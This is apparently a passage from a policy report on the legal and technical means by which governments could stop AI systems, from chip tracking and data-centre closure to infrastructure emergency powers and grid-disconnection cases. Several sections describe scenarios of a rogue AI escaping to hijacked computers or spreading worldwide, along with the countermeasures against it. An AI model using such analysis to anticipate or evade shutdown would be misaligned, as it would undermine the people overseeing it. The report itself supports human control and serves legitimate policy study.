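None of this amounts to a shutdown capability. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the drafters of an early version avoided mandatory kill switches, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the question of slowing chips down to a later study. The March text also covers only chips that have gone abroad, so the Act would not affect the pump scheduler if it ran in Virginia.

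### Objections from chip makers and foreign buyers

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complains that the industry wants the system proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it that widely. Together with CSET's findings, these accounts make it hard to maintain that location checks are infeasible, although it is still unclear how well they would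 withstand a skilled smuggler.

Losing foreign buyers' trust is a more serious problem. In August 2025 China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia worries that both tracking and hidden controls will make overseas customers stop trusting its products. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, thinks the Act would do more harm than good.

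A timed signal reveals roughly where a chip is but can't turn it off, so a buyer with nothing to hide gives up fairly little. Under remote licensing, the same buyer would give up much more. A German hospital or an Indian bank would have to accept that officials in Washington could disable its computers, perhaps during a trade dispute. Some would buy Chinese chips instead, and the United States would lose whatever control it had over those buyers.

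### Closing a data centre

A data-centre operator can stop a model without knowing anything about it by cutting power to the machines it runs on. If the building loses grid power, batteries take over at once and generators follow, so the operator has to shut those down too or disconnect the racks. An orderly shutdown takes longer than an abrupt one but gives staff time to save the records that investigators will need. The sudden drop in demand from an abrupt shutdown can also disturb the local grid.

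The British amendment would let ministers order such a closure, which would be most useful if the company running the model couldn't or wouldn't stop it. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically while an AI system is confined to data centres. They are much less confident about finding one that has escaped. An internet address might lead investigators to the right building, but a system spread across thousands of hijacked home computers could be effectively impossible to trace.

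A related difficulty arose in an exercise by RAND, the US research organisation, in which participants played the president's senior national-security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that establishing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

### What a worldwide halt would take

Most of MIRI's paper concerns a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development across many countries, which is a larger undertaking than an emergency response. Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures and judge that 15 face no technological obstacle, 12 need significant work and eight lack even a working prototype.

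The measures that are ready are mostly familiar, such as tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and installing controls there that can cut off chips. Securing model weights against theft is less ready. The least ready measures include restricting consumer computers and building models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy useless to most thieves.

The paper then compares the measures with five plans for halting or restricting AI. In one, the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm, first with an emergency shutdown and then with worldwide monitoring of AI computing. Another would stop production of new AI chips. That is easier to verify, because the chips come from a few dozen advanced factories, which rival states can monitor by satellite or by their electricity use. All five plans need substantial control over computing, and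 most depend on at least some of the measures that are furthest from ready.

The grades are preliminary estimates by researchers who favour having the ability to halt AI, and they cover only technology. Inspecting a data centre requires no new technology, for example, but an American inspector cannot enter one in Shanghai unless China agrees. The paper is therefore better evidence of what engineers would have to build than of whether governments could make a halt work.

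### How fast published weights spread

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second can download it in about 13 minutes. A good home connection, at a tenth of that speed, takes a little over two hours.

The EU AI Act can give a company up to 15 working days, or about three weeks, to recall a system. In that time, a single 10-gigabit connection could deliver nearly 2,300 complete copies. If everyone with a copy also passed it to one new person every 13 minutes, one copy would become more than 1,000 in about two and a quarter hours. Real sharing would be slower and less even, but a regulator who acted the next morning would still be far too late to collect every copy.

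Searching for copies of a downloaded model wouldn't help much. A cloud company could scan its customers' storage for files that match the original exactly, but changing just one of the model's trillion numbers would prevent a match, and people routinely adapt the models they download. The scan also couldn't find copies on disconnected drives.

Running the model is harder than copying it. The weights alone need a terabyte of fast memory, which would nearly fill eight of Nvidia's H200 chips at 141 gigabytes each. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter would cut the hardware needed by about half, usually with some loss of quality. Few households own such a machine, so controls on chips and cloud accounts can still limit how many people use a very large model after its release, but they don't limit the use of small models that run on a laptop.

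A developer that has kept a model private can help protect it by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10 million bits per second means a thief needs more than nine days to copy the weights over the network, which gives security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. This defence no longer works once someone publishes the weights. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat limits on access and open release as essential to most of the plans they examine.

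### Blocking networks, and RAND's global options

A network operator can isolate one data centre in minutes if it controls the connections. The model keeps running but can't reach anyone outside, which lets investigators study it without destroying evidence. Blocking a service across a country can take hours or days, and some users will get round the block, as happened with Grok. Neither measure would stop a model on a water company's own server from controlling the pumps.

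In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a far more extreme case, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. He looks for measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excludes cutting power to particular data centres, which he regards as a more local response.

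A government could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may well have that kind of protection. The pulses might do more damage to power grids than to the AI system. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

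Shutting down the internet would be difficult in a different way. Vermeer examines three methods:

- **Routing.** Large network companies tell one another where to send traffic. If nearly all of the biggest withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of them are outside the United States.
- **The domain name system.** This turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
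- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. With more than 1,500 exchanges, 600 active or planned cables, and many satellite and private links, some traffic would still get through.

At best, any of these measures would contain the system. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to coordinate.

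The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue system. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves across networks and use up the computing power it needs. Others would hunt it down and delete it. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the alternatives, partly because the hunter programs could have whole data centres to themselves, while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could find. But nobody has shown that they would work. A program with enough freedom to beat a capable opponent may also be hard to control, and strict limits might make it lose.

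Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries in advance. His analysis is preliminary and concerns a hypothetical disaster, and his conclusion does not apply to a model misbehaving in a few known buildings. He notes that if officials can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be a better option.

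## Government control over AI that runs critical infrastructure

A water company can disconnect an AI system that schedules its pumps within seconds, wherever the model runs and whoever holds the weights. A government that wants people back in charge of the pumps can therefore order the water company to disconnect the system, without involving the AI developer. The model's other customers keep their service, and officials deal with a business that has a local address and a regulator. This works only if the company can run its pumps without the AI. Some laws require companies to prepare for that. Others let officials give orders during an emergency, though legislators mostly wrote these with hackers, storms and fuel shortages in mind.

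### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

Montana nearly required infrastructure companies to be able to switch off their AI. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), introduced by Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, applied wherever an AI system controlled all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company using the AI would have had to be able to disconnect it from the equipment and put people back in charge reasonably quickly. Before a full shutdown, the company would have had to consider the disruption this might cause. It would also have needed a plan for running the facility without the AI, including a fallback mechanism, and would have had to test the plan and review it every year.

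Legislators removed all of this before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the company only has to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan the company has already written for federal regulators is enough. The Act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for lacking one, and the company doesn't have to test it or show it to anyone. One of the standards the Act cites, "ISO/IEC 4200", seems to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

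The water company would have had to find out whether its night shift could still run the pumps by hand under the original wording, but the enacted wording meant it could switch the scheduler on before writing about the risks.

The legislature also narrowed the range of systems covered. The original bill covered any machine-learning system in control of a facility, but the Act covers only systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one, and it does not define that phrase. It exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task". It also exempts tools that communicate in natural language to answer questions or generate content, if an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. A supplier that built a pump scheduler on a chatbot model might try to claim this exemption, although sending commands to a pump is very different from answering a question.

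Most of the Act restrains the government. State and local restrictions on owning or using computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this as strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to a law, with the burden of proof on the government. To ban AI from water systems, Montana would have to show that a milder rule, such as requiring a person to enter each schedule, would not be enough.

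The original bill's examples of compelling interests included ensuring that people could shut down AI in critical infrastructure facilities and take back control. The enacted version replaces this with ensuring that the facilities have a risk-management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but without the legislature's explicit support.

The Act doesn't bind the federal government. It might not cover a one-off emergency order by a state official either, because it defines government actions as laws, rules, permits and similar measures that a government entity has "enacted". The infrastructure duty, set out in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), is in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property, and it names no utility regulator to check compliance.

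Other states took up the right to compute more readily than the duty concerning critical infrastructure. At about the same time, Arizona enacted a law that stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home, but it does not address power stations or waterworks. New Hampshire legislators proposed adding the right to the state constitution, but MultiState reported in April 2025 that the idea had made less progress there.

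### European duties to oversee, stop and report

The EU AI Act is closer to Montana's original bill because it will require AI safety components for water, gas, heating or electricity to have a stop button that leaves them in a safe state. The safe state depends on the equipment. For example, turning off every water pump protects the motors but could leave a hospital on high ground without water.

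The infrastructure company must also put competent, trained people in charge of overseeing the system, give them the authority to intervene, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It doesn't need to wait for an order, so it could stop using the system much sooner than under the withdrawal procedure for unsafe products.

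However, the Act does not require the company to prove that it can keep supplying water after pressing the stop button. That requirement comes from separate EU laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of essential services, which apply whether or not the company uses AI. A water company could therefore have a good stop button but a poor continuity plan, and different regulators might be responsible for each.

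A supplier must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, compared with 15 days for most other serious incidents. The word "irreversible" is a problem because, on a plain reading, it excludes serious disruptions that are later reversed, such as a city losing its water for eight hours. The supplier would have to report such a disruption only if it also caused another listed harm, such as damage to people's health, and even then the two-day deadline might not apply. Regulators would miss many incidents that could warn them of a worse one.

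### How much control a human can keep

The voluntary guidance that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies published in December 2025 applies to AI in operational technology generally, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. It therefore also covers systems that the EU duties would probably miss, such as the cost-saving pump scheduler. The agencies recommend that infrastructure companies have manual or conventional fallbacks, include AI failures in their existing safety procedures and incident plans, and test AI away from live equipment first. They are especially wary of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and advise that these almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. They also say that people remain responsible for safety whatever the software recommends.

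The agencies also want a human in the loop, but how closely a person can check the AI's decisions depends on the system's speed. The pump scheduler produces 32 schedules in an eight-hour shift. An engineer who spent five minutes checking each one would need two hours and 40 minutes, which is tedious but possible. An AI that adjusts a power grid every four seconds issues 7,200 sets of instructions in the same shift, and nobody can approve them one by one. Operators instead have to set limits that the AI can't exceed, watch for trouble, and be able to take over.

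Companies often fail to practise taking over from an AI. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament on its cybersecurity bill, many organisations have continuity plans that they have never tested from start to finish, especially with systems down, no help from suppliers and managers under time pressure. A government order to disconnect an AI could create all of those conditions at once. Montana's original bill would have required companies to run such tests, whereas the agencies can only recommend them.

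### American orders to electricity and pipeline companies

The US government already gives electricity companies emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Energy Department can order companies to generate, deliver or exchange power on broad grounds: war, a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". An order that conflicts with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the department can renew it.

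The department has used this power during storms and heatwaves. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open just before its planned closure, and then renewed the order. These orders require equipment to run, but the department could perhaps argue that disconnecting a faulty AI was also necessary to deliver electricity. However, the section does not mention software or give officials an obvious power to remove it.

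In 2015 Congress added a better-suited power, section 215A of the same Act. It lets the president declare a grid security emergency if an electronic attack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack is disrupting the grid or is about to. The Energy Secretary can then order the companies that own, run or use critical parts of the grid to take emergency measures. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it. No president declared such an emergency in the power's first ten years.

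An order to disconnect an AI that hackers had taken over would fit section 215A well, but an order to disconnect one that made a mistake on its own would not, because the attack has to be malicious. Loss of control, such as an AI agent breaking into a grid company's computers without any person telling it to, falls somewhere in between, because government lawyers would have to argue that software can act maliciously.

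Pipelines come under a different agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). It can issue a security directive without the usual public consultation if it decides it must act immediately to protect transport. The directive lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it.

The TSA used this power after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware in May 2021. Colonial shut down its pipeline for about five days, and parts of the south-eastern United States ran short of petrol. The agency's directives require the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents quickly and to separate their business networks from their control systems, so that fuel can keep flowing if the office computers fail. The TSA could issue a similar directive requiring companies to be able to disconnect AI. But it would have to tie the requirement to a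 security threat, and poor performance by the AI would probably not qualify on its own.

### Australia's power to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 goes further than the American laws by letting government specialists work directly on a company's computers. Parliament added this power in 2021. It applies when an incident affects critical infrastructure and there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, economy, defence or security. The Home Affairs minister must also conclude that no other regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.

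The minister can then authorise three measures. The department can demand information. It can direct the company to take or stop an action if the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly. As a last resort, it can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, to intervene. The agency's staff can change or disconnect the company's computers, but only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree. An authorisation lasts no more than 20 days, and the measures must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Ignoring a direction can lead to two years in prison.

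At first, the government could use these powers only in response to a cyber incident, which the Act defines in terms of unauthorised access or interference. If an AI that schedules a water company's pumps drained the tanks using permissions the company had given it, that would probably not count. In late 2024 Parliament let the government demand information and give companies directions in other serious incidents too, so it could perhaps now order a water company to disconnect a faulty AI. The government can still intervene directly only in response to a cyber incident. No minister is publicly known to have used any of the three powers before the 2024 change.

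If officials distrust a supplier, the minister can also order an infrastructure company to take or avoid a particular action to reduce a security risk, but only after an adverse assessment by ASIO, the domestic intelligence service.

When a company can't carry out an order, the state can send in its own engineers. However, the Signals Directorate's staff know much more about intruders than about how a particular city's pumps behave when the tanks are low. They could disconnect the scheduler within minutes, but they would still need the water company's staff to keep the water supply running.

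### Part 4 of the British bill

The last-resort shutdown clause that British MPs and peers proposed would have amended the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government supports the powers over infrastructure companies in Part 4 of the bill. At the end of November 2026 the bill was still not law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) describes a phased introduction with consultation on technical thresholds, so some duties will start later still.

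Part 4 would let a minister give directions to regulators and regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. In a Lords speech that Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister called these powers "essential last-resort levers". The minister's examples were telling a sector to follow new guidance in a crisis and making an organisation remove an intruder from its network. A Conservative peer complained in the same debate that artificial intelligence did not seem to feature in the bill at all. The powers can still reach AI, because a direction about a network can cover any software that runs on it.

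The government's proposed powers to make a company stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product would also go into Part 4. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that these powers would apply to companies in energy, water, transport and health, as well as data centres and IT service providers.

Under the amendments published by the UK Parliament, each direction must name the supplier and product and allow a reasonable time to comply. It must also give reasons, unless the minister thinks doing so would harm national security. The minister could order the company to hire an approved security expert. Further regulations could require companies to refer certain purchases to the government in advance, which would let officials stop a water company from installing a risky scheduler. Blocking the installation is much cheaper than removing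 the scheduler after the old controls and the people who understood them have gone.

The government adapted these powers from the law it used against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In October 2022 it ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei's products from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The long deadline shows how much a company can come to depend on a supplier. A company can disconnect software faster than it can replace thousands of radio masts, but a water company that had built its staffing and maintenance around one scheduler might still need months to replace it properly.

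The new version allows more secrecy than the Huawei law. Ministers would not have to publicly designate the supplier as a risk or send it a copy of the direction, Martin reports. They would normally have to publish a notice, but it would only need to name the company receiving the direction. If the notice named a water company but not the maker of its scheduler, other water companies wouldn't know whether they had the same problem. An annual report to Parliament would give the number of directions and the sectors involved.

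Parliament might see somewhat more of the general directions. In a letter of 19 February, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), the government said it would lay copies before Parliament by default. Where national security prevented this, it might brief individual opposition spokespeople or let members read the directions in private rooms.

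Peers have also questioned whether the companies receiving these orders will be ready for them. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Lords committee found in November the bill falls short of the security standards the country needs.

### Ordering a grid AI off

Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. Every four seconds, it sends instructions to 40 power stations and to 60,000 home batteries that can together supply 300 megawatts. At 5 p.m. on a winter evening, demand is 5,000 megawatts and rising by 10 megawatts a minute. Officials learn that the AI has been running the grid too close to its limits and want to shut it down.

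Whether they can order this depends on the country and on why the AI is misbehaving.

| Power | Faulty AI, no attacker | AI under attackers' control | Supplier that officials distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency electricity order (202(c)) | Perhaps, if electricity runs short | Perhaps, on the same ground | Probably not |
| US grid security order (215A) | No | Yes, after the president declares an emergency | Only if an attack is imminent |
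| Australian direction to the company | Perhaps, since the 2024 changes | Yes, if the company can't or won't respond | Under the separate power that needs an ASIO assessment |
| UK Part 4 (proposed) | Only if national security is at risk | Yes, if national security is at risk | Yes, on the same condition |

These laws are hardest to apply to an ordinary fault in the AI, even though one could black out as many homes as an attack. The grid company would probably disconnect a plainly dangerous AI without an order. Officials would need the power to order a disconnection mainly when the company disagreed about the danger or feared the cost of disconnecting the AI.

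If the AI stopped at 5 p.m. with nothing to replace it, the power stations would hold roughly their last output while demand kept rising. Automatic controls at the stations would absorb small differences between supply and demand. Four dispatchers telephoning ten stations each, at two minutes a call, would need 20 minutes to give them all new instructions, and demand would rise by another 200 megawatts in that time. If the gap grew too large, protective equipment would start cutting power to some neighbourhoods to save the rest of the grid.

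The batteries could cause a second problem two hours later. If each had ten kilowatt-hours left and kept following its last instruction to supply five kilowatts, all 60,000 would run out at about 7 p.m. The grid would lose 300 megawatts while people were cooking dinner.

A safer return to manual operation would go roughly like this:

1. The control room calls the ministry back on a known number to confirm the order, because a forged shutdown order would be a good way to attack a grid.
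2. Dispatchers bring spare power stations online and ask neighbouring grids for help. They need at least 200 megawatts to cover the 20 minutes of calls, plus enough to replace their largest station if it fails.
3. Engineers block the AI's commands but, if the order allows, let it keep making forecasts for staff to check.
4. An older control program takes over a few stations at a time, starting from their current output so that nothing jumps.
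5. Engineers cancel the AI's logins and replace any instructions still stored in the batteries.
6. Dispatchers run the grid with wider safety margins, which costs more. If supply still falls short, they cut power to different areas in turn.
7. The company saves the records and agrees with officials on what must change before the AI can return.

At 3 a.m., when demand might rise by only two megawatts a minute, the same 20 minutes of telephone calls would leave a gap of 40 megawatts. Unless the AI is damaging the grid, a good order would therefore let the company wait until night to switch over. The British proposal for a reasonable compliance period would allow this.

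Nearly everything on the list has to be in place before the order arrives. Someone has to keep the older program's map of the grid up to date while the AI is in use. The telephones must work in a power cut. The batteries need a built-in rule to stop following old instructions after, say, 15 minutes, with the exact time varying between batteries so that they don't all switch off together. The company needs a supplier contract that lets it disable the AI without losing the rest of the control system.

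Some of the necessary rules are already in place. US grid control centres must have a backup that can take over within two hours if the main centre fails, but a backup centre that runs the same AI would not help if the AI itself were at fault. According to Westminster Brief, the British bill would also cover companies that control large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. This would matter if a separate firm, rather than the grid company, controlled the 60,000 batteries.

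Manual operation can work, as it did in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers broke into three electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours, although the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for much longer. This worked because the equipment still had manual switches and staff knew how to use them.

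Keeping dispatchers who can do the work manually costs money. Having four extra dispatchers on duty day and night takes about 20 employees, allowing for shifts, holidays and training. A company that bought the AI partly to save on their salaries has little reason to keep them, so a regulator that wants a manual fallback may have to require it and let the company recover the cost through customers' bills.

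## When data centres and AI services are themselves critical infrastructure

When a water company disconnects the AI model that schedules its pumps, the model keeps running for other users. If a government shuts down the model or the data centre that runs it, the order can also disrupt hospitals and banks where the model was causing no problems. Governments increasingly treat large data centres as critical infrastructure and tell their owners to keep them running through storms, cyberattacks and power cuts. Under a shutdown power, the same owners must also be ready to turn them off. These requirements conflict partly because the batteries and generators that protect a data centre from power cuts also keep it running if someone cuts its grid supply to shut it down.

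### How data centres gained protected status

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that water and energy already had. Operators got closer contact with the security agencies and a promise of help in a crisis, but no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose duties on data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Operators would have to secure their networks, report serious incidents within 24 hours and warn affected customers, a minister told the Lords in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief.

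The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already lists data-centre and cloud providers alongside energy and water suppliers. They must plan for backups, disaster recovery and crises, and the largest face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive does not cover data centres that companies run only for themselves.

The United States has no equivalent. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 critical sectors, and data centres belong mostly to the information technology sector, where security standards are largely voluntary. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, points out that federal grid reliability standards don't bind data centres either. That is changing, but the new rules come from electricity regulators, who worry more about a data centre's effect on the grid than about what its customers would lose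 if it stopped working.

A data centre can still be ordered to shut down. But its operator could be fined for breaching its continuity duties if it complies, or for defying the order if it keeps running. Customers might also sue for breach of contract if the service stops. A shutdown law could address this with one sentence stating that a company that obeys an order does not breach its continuity duties.

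### Whether an AI model should count as an essential service

The NIS2 directive might already cover hosted models, since it defines cloud computing broadly enough to include many services used over the internet. In the UK, another part of the bill lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services, which could perhaps include AI developers. The minister gave the example of Synnovis, which runs pathology tests for some NHS hospitals. In 2024 criminals locked its files, which delayed 11,000 appointments. A model that analyses scans for the same hospitals could become just as important.

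To judge how critical a model is, it is better to ask how soon an essential service would fail without it, and whether the service could switch to something else first, than to count its users. A chatbot that 100 million people use for emails and homework could go offline for a day with little danger to anyone. A specialised model with 40 customers could matter far more if all 40 are water companies that no longer know how to schedule their pumps without it. A model can also be essential to only some of its customers.

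If a government designated a model as critical infrastructure, it could require the developer to reserve capacity for essential customers, report outages and give notice before retiring a version. These duties would be useful, but the developer could also cite the designation to resist a shutdown order or ask for priority during a power shortage. A duty to keep a particular model running might leave customers using a model with known flaws. Water companies would also have less reason to pay for their own fallback if the state had promised them uninterrupted service.

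The EU's law on digital resilience in finance avoids some of these problems. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier doesn't fix a serious risk, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service, but must give them time to move. Something similar would suit AI. The water supply or the hospital would be the essential service, and the AI developer would be its supplier. Regulators would watch the developer closely and could still order a customer to stop using its service.

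### What happened when data centres dropped off the Virginia grid

The best-documented cases of data centres suddenly disconnecting come from Virginia, and none was related to a shutdown order. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, lightning protection on a power line failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, reported in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second but reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

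Many of the data centres were set to switch to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and stay on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. At the third fault, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at once and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts. Supply now exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal before operators brought it down. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous, but warned that a bigger loss of demand could be, and that data centres reconnecting all at once would also be hard to manage.

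A bigger loss came on 22 July 2026, after an overheated connection broke on another Virginian line. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event PJM has seen and nearly 4% of the demand it was serving. The grid was back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

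These events show that a grid can survive the sudden loss of several data centres, and that the first loss can trigger a second. They provide almost no evidence about the harm that losing AI would cause, because the computers switched to batteries and generators and their users probably noticed very little.

Users would certainly notice an AI shutdown, but its effect on the grid would depend on the method. If engineers unloaded one model and left its chips idle, electricity demand would fall only partly. If officials closed several large data centres at once, including their generators, the effect on the grid would be something like the Virginian events. A group of data centres using 3,000 megawatts could instead shut down over half an hour, at 100 megawatts a minute, and power stations could adjust much more easily. Somebody would have to warn the grid operator, but the American kill-switch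 bill wouldn't require officials to consult anybody responsible for electricity before giving an order.

### What NERC has required since

NERC's first strong response was a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind it issues, which its board approved in April 2026, according to minutes in NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026). The draft alert in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as checking a data centre's equipment before it connects, recording how the centre behaves during faults, and setting up a direct line between its staff and the grid's control room. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions weren't binding on them, data centres or anyone else, and there was no penalty for failing to take them.

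On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) says that more certainty is needed than voluntary timelines provide. The Virginian data centres disconnected from the grid again six days after the order.

The new standards would apply to sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set of NERC standards leaves out the most relevant rule, which would require a minimum ability to stay connected through a brief fault. NERC expects to add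 it in 2027.

### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 is better evidence of what customers lose. According to Amazon, two automated programs updating the same address record interfered with each other and left it blank. Other software could no longer find an important database service in Amazon's northern Virginia region.

Amazon fixed the record in under three hours, but the region took more than 14 hours to recover fully. Systems that depended on the database had built up a backlog, and for much of the day customers had trouble starting new machines there. Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports about more than 3,500 companies. British banks and the UK tax authority's website were among those affected, although the fault was in the United States. An insurance analytics firm estimated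 insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a wide range that mostly reflects limited knowledge of which organisations depend on which services.

A government that turned off a widely used model for three hours should therefore not expect the model's customers to be back to normal as soon as it is turned on again. Hidden dependence is just as likely with AI, since a hospital may not know which model its scheduling software uses.

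But the comparison exaggerates the damage in one way, because a cloud region holds the databases and login systems that a business needs to operate, whereas a model is usually one component among many. When Anthropic cut off two models worldwide in June 2026, its customers kept their own data and could switch to its older models. The comparison could also understate the harm, because Amazon's engineers were trying to restore the service from the first minute. Under a shutdown order, nobody may restart the model until officials agree, and the June cutoff lasted more than two weeks.

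### Texas's power to cut off large electricity users

Texas already has a law for disconnecting data centres. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* became law in 2025 and applies in the region run by ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid. ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 gigawatts in 2024. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), one of the law's four aims is to protect households from power cuts by making large users share them.

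The law's connection standards apply to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, unless the state's utility regulator sets a lower threshold. These sites must disclose any backup generators that can meet at least half their demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the local utility make such a site run on its generators or cut its demand.

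The duty to install disconnection equipment covers any customer that connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network after 31 December 2025, with no 75-megawatt threshold. Before the customer connects, the utility must have the equipment and a plan in place to cut the customer's supply during "firm load shed", when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers to save the grid from collapse. Critical natural gas facilities are exempt, as are industrial sites where a power cut would put lives at risk on the premises. A data centre that holds hospital records probably couldn't use the industrial exemption, because the danger would arise at the hospital.

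ERCOT must also set up a voluntary scheme that pays users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission applied the law to a 260-megawatt AI data centre, the second planned beside a wind farm. Together, the two data centres would use about 525 megawatts, roughly twice what the wind farm can produce. The commission ruled that the new site must be able to cut its entire demand within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, Utility Dive reports. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable. Crusoe, the developer, objected that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. The commission replied, in effect, that if one data centre stayed on while the other went off, the wind farm's power still wouldn't reach anybody else.

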